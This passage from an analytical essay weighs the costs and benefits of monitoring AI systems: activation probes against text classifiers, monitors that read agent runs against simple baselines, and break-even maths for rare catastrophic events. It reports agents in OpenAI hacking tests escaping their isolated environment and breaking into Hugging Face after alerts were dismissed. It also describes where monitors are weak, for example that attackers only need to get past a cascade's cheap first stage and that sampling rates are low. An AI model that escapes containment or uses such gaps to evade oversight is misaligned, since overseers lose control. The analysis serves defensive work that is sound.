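Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that use less compute in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They compared probes with text monitors of several sizes on prompts about biological weapons. Ordinary AUC is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates, so they measured performance only where between 0.1% and 10% of harmless prompts raised an alarm. A probe that used the highest running average of its token scores performed about as well as a text monitor 2% of the size of the main model. A mean probe did worse than even the smallest text monitor, which was 0.6% of the size of the main model.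 In a long prompt, one dangerous passage hardly affects the mean. Guan, Chen and Pan's texts averaged under 460 tokens, which may explain why the mean probe did so well in their comparison.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a monitor. It did slightly better than a text monitor a quarter of the main model's size and almost as well as one of the full size, while using an assumed figure of about 4% of the main model's computation. When a probe or a monitor of this kind screened prompts for the most computationally demanding classifier, total computation fell more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. These computation figures are only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the sizes of its models secret. The attacks in the test data were aimed at other monitors, so the results don't show how well these monitors would perform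 against people trying to defeat them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system built for real traffic. A probe reads the main model's activations throughout every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a text monitor based on a smaller Claude model reads the user's prompt and the response together. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the text monitor's (45%).

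The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe that learned to treat every token in such an exchange as harmful would raise alarms about harmless sentences elsewhere. Training therefore averages the probe's harm scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm, and gives most weight to the tokens where the average is highest.

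From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to traffic for another model, Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computation to run.

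Judging by these figures, the text monitor seems worth its cost as long as it reads only the exchanges the probe escalates. It clears more than 99% of them. Without it, the company would have to refuse all 55,000 or raise the probe's alarm threshold and let more attacks through.

The paper compares the security of four systems by counting the serious weaknesses that people found when Anthropic paid them to attack each one. A weakness counts as serious if it let attackers get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

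| | Relative computation | Traffic refused or flagged | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for prompt and response | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One text monitor for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small text monitor, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a text monitor | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the second, and the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. A newer text monitor and better engineering cut the computation by a factor of three, putting a smaller text monitor in front cut it by a further factor of about 1.8, and replacing that smaller monitor with a probe cut it by a factor of eight. The probe saved this much because the first stage had taken 77% of the third system's computation, which the probe reduced to almost nothing,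 and because the share of traffic that reached the second stage fell from about 10% to 5.5%.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier figure one uses. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in its first version to 0.05% in the last system, which uses a probe. But the table gives a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The second and third systems, which use no probe, refused even less than the probe system, which flagged about 140 more exchanges per million than the third. The probe may not be the cause of this difference, because the figures come from different periods and different models, but it did flag more harmless scientific questions in a separate test.

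The 0.05% includes any flagged exchanges that really were harmful, so it is not exactly the false-positive rate. If 100 in every million exchanges were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags, or one in five, would be correct.

The evidence on security is weaker than 198,000 attempts might suggest. If the last system were no more secure than the third, the chance of finding at most one serious weakness in that many attempts would still be about 48%. If it were only as secure as the oldest design, the chance would be about 12%. Some of the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. Encouragingly, about 1,700 hours of attacks produced no method that worked on all eight questions, whereas outside experts found such methods against the third system. The safest conclusion is that the company saved much computation with no visible loss of security.

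A test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks gives a clearer reason to combine the probe with a text monitor. At the same false-positive rate, the probe let through fewer harmful responses than the smaller text monitor and almost as few as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger text monitor worked best, better than combining the two text monitors. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text monitor's than the two text monitors' scores were with each other, so the probe and the text monitor could make up for some of each other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

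### When the cheap option fails

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. A business that builds a product on another company's model usually receives only text. It could run the conversation through its own copy of an open model and probe that, but running the second model would remove the probe's computational advantage. A 32-billion-parameter model would need about 32 trillion operations to process 500 tokens, eight times as many as a text monitor with 4 billion parameters.

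Guan and colleagues tried this with responses from two smaller models, and it performed worse and cost more. The first column repeats the AUCs for the model the probes were built on.

| AUC, complete response | Probes' own model | Small model | Small reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Text monitor, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
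| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The mean probe was the best of the four probes on its own model, but here it did much worse than the rolling probe. Part of its decline must come from the different responses, because the text monitors also got worse, though by much less.

A business without access to activations can still use a cascade of two text monitors. In Anthropic's figures, this cascade cost eight times as much as the version with a probe, but less than a fifth as much as the original single text monitor. Part of the saving over the single monitor came from a newer model and better engineering.

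Traffic that differs from the training data is a problem even for a company with full access. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult examples by hand, their probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered its score for a serious conversation. A small amount of new data may fix this. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the best text monitor. But the researchers didn't give the text monitors the same extra training, so this comparison favours the probe, just as many medical comparisons favour the new algorithm over an untuned regression.

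Attackers will deliberately look for traffic of this kind. In a cascade, they only need the first stage to score a conversation as harmless, because the better monitor will then never check it. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious. They advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions because targeted attacks can fool it, though these attacks often require access to the model's internals. As in the hospital's cascade, checking a random sample of low-scoring cases would help reveal what the first stage misses. Adding 1% of all traffic to the 5.5% that the probe escalates would increase the text monitor's computation by about a fifth.

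The company also has to train a new probe whenever it replaces the main model, because a probe's weights apply to only one model's activations. It can keep using a text monitor on the new model's responses, although it should recheck the monitor's alarm level. If the company releases a new model every few months, the labelled examples and tests for each new probe may cost more than running it.

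## Does watching an AI agent's whole run beat simpler checks?

An agent can make a mistake that doesn't show in the user's request or the final answer. For example, a customer-service agent may look up an order, skip the eligibility check, issue a refund anyway, and send the same reply it would have sent if it had done the check. Only a monitor that reads the agent's steps can find that mistake. But simpler checks can detect many other failures from signs such as an error message or an unusual number of steps, and a monitor that reads the whole run often improves on those checks by less than its score suggests.

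### Before the first step

Judging a run is cheapest before it starts, when a company can still give the task to a better model or to a person. After a language model processes the request, but before it writes anything, its activations carry some information about how the task will go. Lugoloobi and colleagues (2026) used probes on these activations to predict whether a model would succeed, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) note in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Like other probes, these take almost no compute to run once trained.

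Chance limits how accurate a prediction made at the start of a run can be. Most agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same request can succeed one day and fail the next, yet both runs get the same score. Suppose half of a company's tasks fail 10% of the time and the other half 50%. A predictor that sorted the two kinds of task perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.74, and raising it would require information from the runs themselves.

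A company can also screen users, much as the probe screens tasks, by checking who a customer is and what they want the agent for before granting access. It pays for this once per customer instead of once per run. Good vetting also makes a costly misuse monitor harder to justify. By Baker's formula for the test tradeoff, if vetting cut the share of harmful runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to monitor ten times as many runs to gain one net true positive.

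Neither the probe nor the vetting can detect what happens later. Someone may steal a vetted customer's account, or an agent working for an honest customer may read a corrupted file at step nine and treat it as accurate. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* that a failed run can begin with the same correct actions as a successful one.

### Counting the steps

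Naagarajan and Streif measured how much a monitor gains from looking inside a run. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and software checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, failed 596 of 660 runs. In most of the failures, it gave up early, often by politely passing the customer to a human, and did nothing harmful.

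Their main monitor needs no examples of failure. Just before each step, it compares the agent's activations with their usual values in successful runs:

z = √[ (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ]

Here hᵢ is one of the d activations, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the steps of successful runs. The run's score is the highest z of any step, so a single very unusual step can set off the alarm.

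| AUC for detecting a failed run | Both | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Likeness of the text to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The judge, a text monitor with 24 billion parameters, labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the probability it gave to failure, but this still did no better than guessing. Success depends on the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. Naagarajan and Streif tried only one prompt, and a judge that could inspect the database might do much better.

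Naagarajan and Streif argue that researchers should report a monitor's gain over the best content-free rule, not its raw score. An AUC of 0.787 is 0.287 above guessing but only 0.071 above counting steps. Activations add 0.209 to the step count's AUC for the shop but only 0.014 for the airline. If 5% of runs failed, Baker's approximation implies that the shop would have to monitor at least 58 runs to gain one net true positive, and the airline at least 820.

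Even 820 runs might be worthwhile, because scoring a run takes about a third of a millisecond. Upkeep is the larger burden, because the monitor, like a probe, needs new examples whenever the company changes the agent.

The gains are uncertain because only 64 runs succeeded, 46 for the airline and 18 for the shop. These runs define what is normal and are also the only successes against which an AUC can compare the failures, although the monitor never scored a successful run against a reference that included it. The 95% confidence interval is 0.708 to 0.857 for activations and 0.652 to 0.777 for step count. Naagarajan and Streif planned tests in advance to compare activations with transcript length and with the text monitor, but not with step count, the strongest content-free rule.

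Results on other tasks are mixed. In seven further tests on arithmetic and financial questions, the activation monitor did better than transcript length in four, equally well in one and worse in two. However, when an open model replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the AUC of the text-similarity monitor fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A text monitor that does well with simulated customers may therefore do much worse with real ones.

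Simple counts also did well in the study by Pan and colleagues, which covered 2,183 runs by web-browsing agents built on five models. They summarised each run so far in 31 counts, rates and yes-or-no facts, such as repeated actions and failed clicks, and fed these to a logistic regression. On live websites, the regression's AUC was 0.72 to 0.84 for the four models whose token probabilities are available, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for a method that uses those probabilities.

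They then asked each agent for its next decision several times at every step and measured how much its answers varied. This raised the AUC by only 0.005 to 0.019 on live websites. On a second set of tasks, it raised the AUC for one model and lowered it for the other four. Repeated queries are hard to justify here because they multiply the cost of running the agent. The counts may look better than they are, though, because every step after an agent's first uncorrected error is labeled as failing. Late steps are therefore more likely to have that label, and the main comparison doesn't include a rule that uses only the step number.

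### Naming the last step

When a run fails, a developer wants to know which step caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures in three sets of runs. Their activation monitor was right in 31%, 53% and 12% of failures in the same sets. GPT-4o, given the full run, also did worse than the rule in every set.

The rule does so well because of how researchers assign the labels. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run to find the first action after which the correct outcome was out of reach. Only 66 of the 596 failures had one. In the rest, the agent could still have finished the task when it gave up, so by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On 38 failures in which replay did confirm a decisive step, the best rule based on position alone was right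 44.2% of the time and random guessing 42.5%. (Guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps.)

Their procedure for measuring the gain works on any set of labelled runs. It scores rules that always name the first, middle or last step, picks the best on a random half of the runs, and tests it on the other half. The gain is the method's accuracy minus that rule's accuracy. Wheatcroft prefers this difference to the skill score, with good reason. The activation monitor's skill score is −23 where always naming the last step is right 96% of the time.

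Of 30 pairings of a method with a baseline, only six showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In all six, the method was a judge looking for the first mistake in a mathematical solution, where a step's position is a very weak predictor of the mistake. Some published systems also clearly beat simple baselines. On one set of 126 failed runs, RAFFLES named the right step 51.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step.

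A judge may be able to follow a run and still score low. When Naagarajan and Streif told an open judge that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The choice of simple rule also affects the comparison. On the runs where RAFFLES did well, a rule that always names the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best method in the paper that introduced those runs.

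### Flagging faults it cannot see

A judge that reads every step should find faults that a cheaper judge can't. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk, where the agent should identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility and only then refund or escalate. A script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replaying the rest.

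Four of the six kinds of fault don't change the final reply. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It could not have detected them, because its input was the same as for the correct run. It flagged certain replies whether or not the run had a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so faults that can occur only in a refund seemed easier to catch.

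Mohammadi's remedy is to pair every faulty run with the correct run it came from and calculate

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Paired discrimination was zero for the four kinds of hidden fault. The design guarantees this, but it doesn't determine the apparent detection rate. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults, and paired discrimination was still zero.

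When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Part of this gain came from the instruction, which costs nothing to change. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Because only 100 correct runs were tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, the judge's precision could be as low as 55%.

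Reading the whole run did not help catch one kind of fault, where the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented promise to its reply. Paired discrimination for these faults was 0.18 for the step-by-step judge and 0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply. The step-by-step judge flagged all eight apologies that offered a voucher but only one of the 42 replies with other invented promises. It also approved a reply about cancelling a subscription, though no subscription appeared in the run.

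Eight free rules written by Mohammadi, such as "no refund without an eligibility check", did better than the reply-only judge. They caught 200 of the 300 faults with no false alarms on correct runs, while the step-by-step judge caught 257. Together, the rules and the step-by-step judge would catch 259, so a company that already has the rules would catch 59 more faults by adding the judge. In 50 of these, the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. A ninth rule requiring the steps to follow a set sequence would also catch all 50, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the other rules had passed. The judge flagged only 4 of those 47, which is a good argument for paying for it.

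A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faulty ones but couldn't tell them from correct ones. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts from the larger judge tripled the time per run from 10 to 30 seconds without a measurable improvement.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Injected faults can make a judge look better than it will be in use. Mohammadi also let a language model handle 60 cases at the support desk. The rules and the final outcome showed that 13 runs were faulty, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the other 47. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47.

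The judge that was shown less caught five more real faults but raised 14 more false alarms. By net benefit, it is the better choice if missing a fault is more than 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below 26%. At thresholds below about 6%, having a person check every run would be better still.

The step-by-step judge missed seven runs in which the agent looked up the order, did nothing more, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved. None of the planted faults were like this. Thirteen faults are too few to settle which judge is better, the labeling rules can't detect invented promises, and the same model was both the agent and the judge. Still, a company should test a judge on its own agent's mistakes before relying on results from planted ones.

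### What a better judge costs

In *AutoRAS*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the prices of several judges. Their program designs teams of AI agents and uses a judge to mark which of nine kinds of failure, such as repeating steps or losing earlier information, occurred in each run. They labelled 100 runs by hand for all nine kinds, giving 900 yes-or-no judgments.

| Judge | Accuracy | Correct judgments (of 900) | Cost |
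|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | 854 | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 866 | $0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 868 | $4.89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | 869 | $3.62 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better baseline for GPT-5.4 than GPT-4o-mini is, because it is both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 gets only two more judgments right than DeepSeek-V3.2, at an extra $2.36 each. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4's extra accuracy looks cheaper, at about $0.33 per additional correct judgment (14 more for $4.58).

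You can't tell from accuracy what an extra correct judgment is worth. If the 14 are false alarms avoided, and each would have taken a minute of work at $30 an hour, they are worth $7. If they are real failures caught, and each would have cost $50, they are worth $700. As in the hospital, a monitor that never flags anything can also look accurate when failures are rare. If only 45 of the 900 labels were "yes", always answering "no" would get 855 right, one more than GPT-4o-mini. Yue and colleagues give no sensitivity or false-positive rate with these figures, so a buyer can't tell how good any of the four judges is at finding failures.

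Replacing the judge's verdicts with random ones lowered the agents' score from 83.0% to 81.2% on a general-knowledge test and from 57.4% to 55.1% on a mathematics test. In this program, then, a judge with 95% accuracy raises scores by about two percentage points compared with one that guesses.

Checking for error messages is another simple baseline. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they built at Huawei that marks steps whose output looks like a warning or an error, shortens the run and passes it to a judge in a single call. These status signals alone found 56.8% of the failed runs in one set (25 of 44) and 31.0% in another (9 of 29). An error doesn't always mean a failed run, because agents often recover, and a misunderstanding may produce no error.

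With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the tool found 69 of the 73 failed runs for $0.42, or about one cent for each of the 35 that the status signals had missed. A rival system that calls the same model several times per run found 68 and cost $2.46. However, every run in the test had failed, so a rule that flagged every run would have found all 73 at no cost. The test therefore can't show whether the judge was worth its cost.

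### Failures that one monitor catches and another misses

A judge can be worth paying for even if a cheap monitor catches just as many failures, as long as the two catch different ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a judge with a statistical monitor that learns from successful runs to predict what the next step will look like. The monitor uses measurements such as which tool the agent called, how long it took and a rough numerical summary of the text. It raises an alarm when its prediction errors build up. Each step takes it less than a millisecond to check.

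The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content entered the run. In the same data, the statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted content, but at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

Dubey also simulated a cascade in which the statistical monitor decides when to call the judge. With an assumed judge that catches 90% of failures, the cascade kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give, while making about 8% of the calls. With the judge's measured rates, the cascade still saved calls but kept only 43% of the detections. A company that relied on the assumed figure would have missed far more failures than it expected.

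A task whose answer software can check may not need either monitor. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task requires. On the runs that inspired them, the checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. Such checks are specific to one kind of task, and they can't find a plausible but wrong number that came from the tool.

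The statistical monitor also depends on which model's runs it learned from. After learning from one model's runs, it had an AUC of 0.527 on another model doing the same tasks and flagged 75% of that model's healthy runs. Learning again from the second model's runs raised the AUC to 0.885. Dubey also collected 30 runs without planting any faults. Eleven failed, and in seven of these the agent had stopped without finishing. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven.

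Dubey also measures whether acting on an alarm helps the agent finish its task, which is unusual. When a check failed, the software returned the agent to an earlier step and let it try again. Retrying alone fixed 16% of the failed runs, and telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45%. With that feedback, the share of tasks completed rose from 52% to 73%, for about one extra model call per run. The gain comes from simple tasks with checkable answers, and agents mostly failed again when the tool itself was broken.

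## Does the test still hold when the harm is rare and catastrophic?

The agents in these studies failed often enough for researchers to count the failures. A company worried about a far worse failure, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network, may never have seen one. It can still compare the benefit of a better monitor with the cost, but it has to guess most of the numbers, and different reasonable guesses can lead to opposite answers.

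### The break-even for a rare event

Suppose a company already has a simple monitor and is considering a costlier one. The costlier monitor is worth buying if, for each exchange it reads,

event rate × added sensitivity × harm averted > running cost + review cost

This is the net benefit calculation in dollars, with false alarms moved to the cost side. The review cost is the extra share of exchanges that the new monitor flags times the cost of checking one.

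In a hypothetical case, each event does $10 million of harm. The simple monitor catches 90% of events and the complex one catches 95%. The complex monitor uses $0.0015 of computation per exchange. It also flags an extra 0.05% of exchanges, which people review at $1 each. These reviews add an average of $0.0005 per exchange, bringing the total cost to $0.002 per exchange.

| Event rate | Value per exchange | Value divided by cost |
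|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 250 million | $0.002 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | $0.05 | 25 |

For a company with a billion exchanges a year, the monitor costs $2 million a year. At the lowest rate it prevents one event every 20 years, and at the highest rate five events a year.

At the lowest rate, reviewers would also have to clear ten million extra false alarms for each extra event caught. At $1 each, those reviews would cost as much as the harm prevented, even before the cost of computation. Reviewers would also be unlikely to still read the alarms carefully after 19 years in which every extra one was false. If they dismissed half of the real events, the event rate needed to break even would double to 1 in 125 million.

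A company that can't tell which rate is right can average over them. If it gives the highest rate a 3% chance and the lowest rate a 97% chance, the monitor is worth about $0.002 per exchange and just breaks even. So the company may have good reason to buy the monitor even if it thinks the lowest rate is far more likely.

### How much can tests show?

If no event has occurred in n exchanges, the rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one. In the invented case, about 750 million exchanges without an event would show that the rate is probably below the break-even point. But this works only if somebody would have noticed an event that the simple monitor missed. Greater harm also requires a longer record. If an event did $10 billion of harm, the company would need 750 billion exchanges without one.

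The added sensitivity is hard to measure too. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between sensitivities s₁ and s₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each monitor needs about this many events:

n ≈ 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

With sensitivities of 95% and 90%, that is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 events per monitor. Running both monitors on the same events reduces the total to about 160 if the new monitor catches everything the old one catches, or about 440 if their misses are unrelated.

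Companies cannot wait for 430 real catastrophes, which would take 4.3 billion exchanges to accumulate even at a rate of 1 in 10 million. They use staged attacks and replays of past incidents instead, so they measure sensitivity only to those. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation and that models may recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped to rank the models but did not give reliable rates.

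A perfect score on a small test also shows little. A monitor that catches all 60 staged attacks may still miss 5% of attacks like them. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attacks without a miss, and variations on one idea wouldn't count as separate trials.

In the invented case, though, a better sensitivity test wouldn't settle whether to buy the monitor. With 430 events per monitor, the added sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points. Throughout that range, the monitor pays for itself if the event rate is 1 in 10 million but not if it is 1 in a billion. The company would probably learn more by counting near misses, such as agents that try to leave their test environment and fail, since these are more common than disasters and show which of the two rates is closer to the truth.

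### Two weeks of warning

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that cheaper tools had already issued alerts.

On 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. OpenAI reports that responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and that on-call staff said the test didn't have to stop. A second alert on 5 July led them to take a compromised service offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, agents reached the internet the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

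A more sensitive monitor would therefore have helped on 27 June only if it had also changed the staff's decision, because the harm averted in the break-even formula is zero when nobody acts on an alarm.

On these tests, OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It has since extended them to far more of its training and testing, and claims that the new system would have alerted its security team before the breach. In a later replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the company already understood the incident when it rebuilt the system.

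A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging, but even two catches in two independent trials would be consistent with a monitor that misses over three quarters of such events.

OpenAI also changed what happens after an alarm. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the paged teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A company could apply the same rule to alerts from an ordinary network tool. If staff had followed it on 27 June, they might have stopped the agents two weeks before the breach without any new monitor.

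### What the new monitoring costs

According to the same August post, OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the models it monitors. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its two-stage classifier on conversations, but the tasks differ a great deal because OpenAI's monitors follow long runs and investigate suspicious ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computation it monitors.

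If an agent's run uses $5 of computation, monitoring it at this rate costs $1. With $10 million of harm per event and five percentage points of added sensitivity, and leaving out reviews, the monitor breaks even at one event in 500,000 runs. Harmful events seem likely to be more common than that in hacking tests on OpenAI's most capable models, given how many escapes OpenAI found between May and September, but they may be rarer for an agent that fills in spreadsheets. A company can therefore justify heavy monitoring for some of its work but not necessarily all of it.

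OpenAI's system is a cascade. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes screen activity first, a model reviews what they flag, and an agent investigates further. A random 5% of the activity that the probes pass is also checked as a safeguard. The riskiest training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

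The random sample can't be relied on to stop a single disaster, because the reviewer would see only one in 20 missed events. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic samples some of its internal traffic at only 0.2%, or one run in 500, and that the incidents in Anthropic's own hacking tests occurred in that part of the traffic.

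### The missing comparison

OpenAI's August post gives the cost of its monitoring but doesn't compare it with anything simpler. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, comes closer. It describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI had controlled such models mainly by checking single actions, but found that a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

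The post gives no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the cost of each extra catch. OpenAI had also worked on the model's behaviour and given users more control over long runs, and replayed runs didn't always repeat the original mistake. Reading the whole run may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares two monitors across 13 evaluations in 24 environments and reports that reading a model's reasoning is far more effective than reading only its outputs. That supports paying to process the extra text, but it doesn't show what the monitor adds to the network alarms or fixed rules that many companies already have.

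The technical report on the Hugging Face incident contains two better candidates for a baseline. One is auto-review, in which a second model checks only the actions that need special permission. It probably costs much less than following every run from start to finish. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI says that both auto-review and the new monitoring would have caught the incident, but a buyer would need to know how many events the new monitoring catches that auto-review misses.

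The other candidate, giving agents the instructions and software that OpenAI normally uses for Codex, costs almost nothing. In experiments that were also preliminary, it cut agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. A hundredfold drop in the event rate covers the full range of the invented case, enough to turn a monitor that pays for itself 25 times over into one that loses money. OpenAI can't always use this remedy. For example, it deliberately left such safeguards out of its hacking tests to measure what the models could do at full strength.

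### Buying a monitor that shows no average gain

A company might have reason to add a costly monitor to a simple one even if the costly one catches no more events on its own. If each catches 90% of events and their misses are unrelated, the two together catch 99%. The extra nine points of sensitivity are worth $0.09 per exchange at an event rate of 1 in 10 million.

The gain depends on how far the misses overlap. If each monitor misses a share m of events and the correlation between their misses is φ, then

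share missed by both = m² + φ × m(1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10% of events (m = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.5, 5.5% of events get past both, so adding the second monitor raises the share caught by 4.5 percentage points. With φ = 1 it adds nothing. Misses probably overlap less between different kinds of monitor, such as Anthropic's probe and text monitor. But monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor trained on much the same data as the agent may also overlook the same things.

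Adding a second monitor also adds false alarms, so a fair test compares the pair with the simple monitor at a lower alarm threshold, where it flags as many exchanges as the pair does. If the simple monitor catches 90% of events at its original threshold and 97% at the lower one, and the pair catches 99%, the second monitor adds two percentage points rather than nine.

People also adapt once they learn what a simple rule flags, so its performance on last year's cases becomes a poor guide to next year's. If the simple monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% and the complex one's from 95% to 90%, the gap would grow from five points to 20, making the complex monitor's advantage worth four times as much. This is a good reason to test both against people who are trying to beat them, as Anthropic did, but a weaker reason to choose the complex monitor, because complex monitors lose accuracy too.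 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

Monitoring also leaves a record that investigators can use after an incident. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. Analysing this material cost roughly $400,000 in computation, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). Without such a record, OpenAI and Hugging Face would have had a much harder time finding out what happened.

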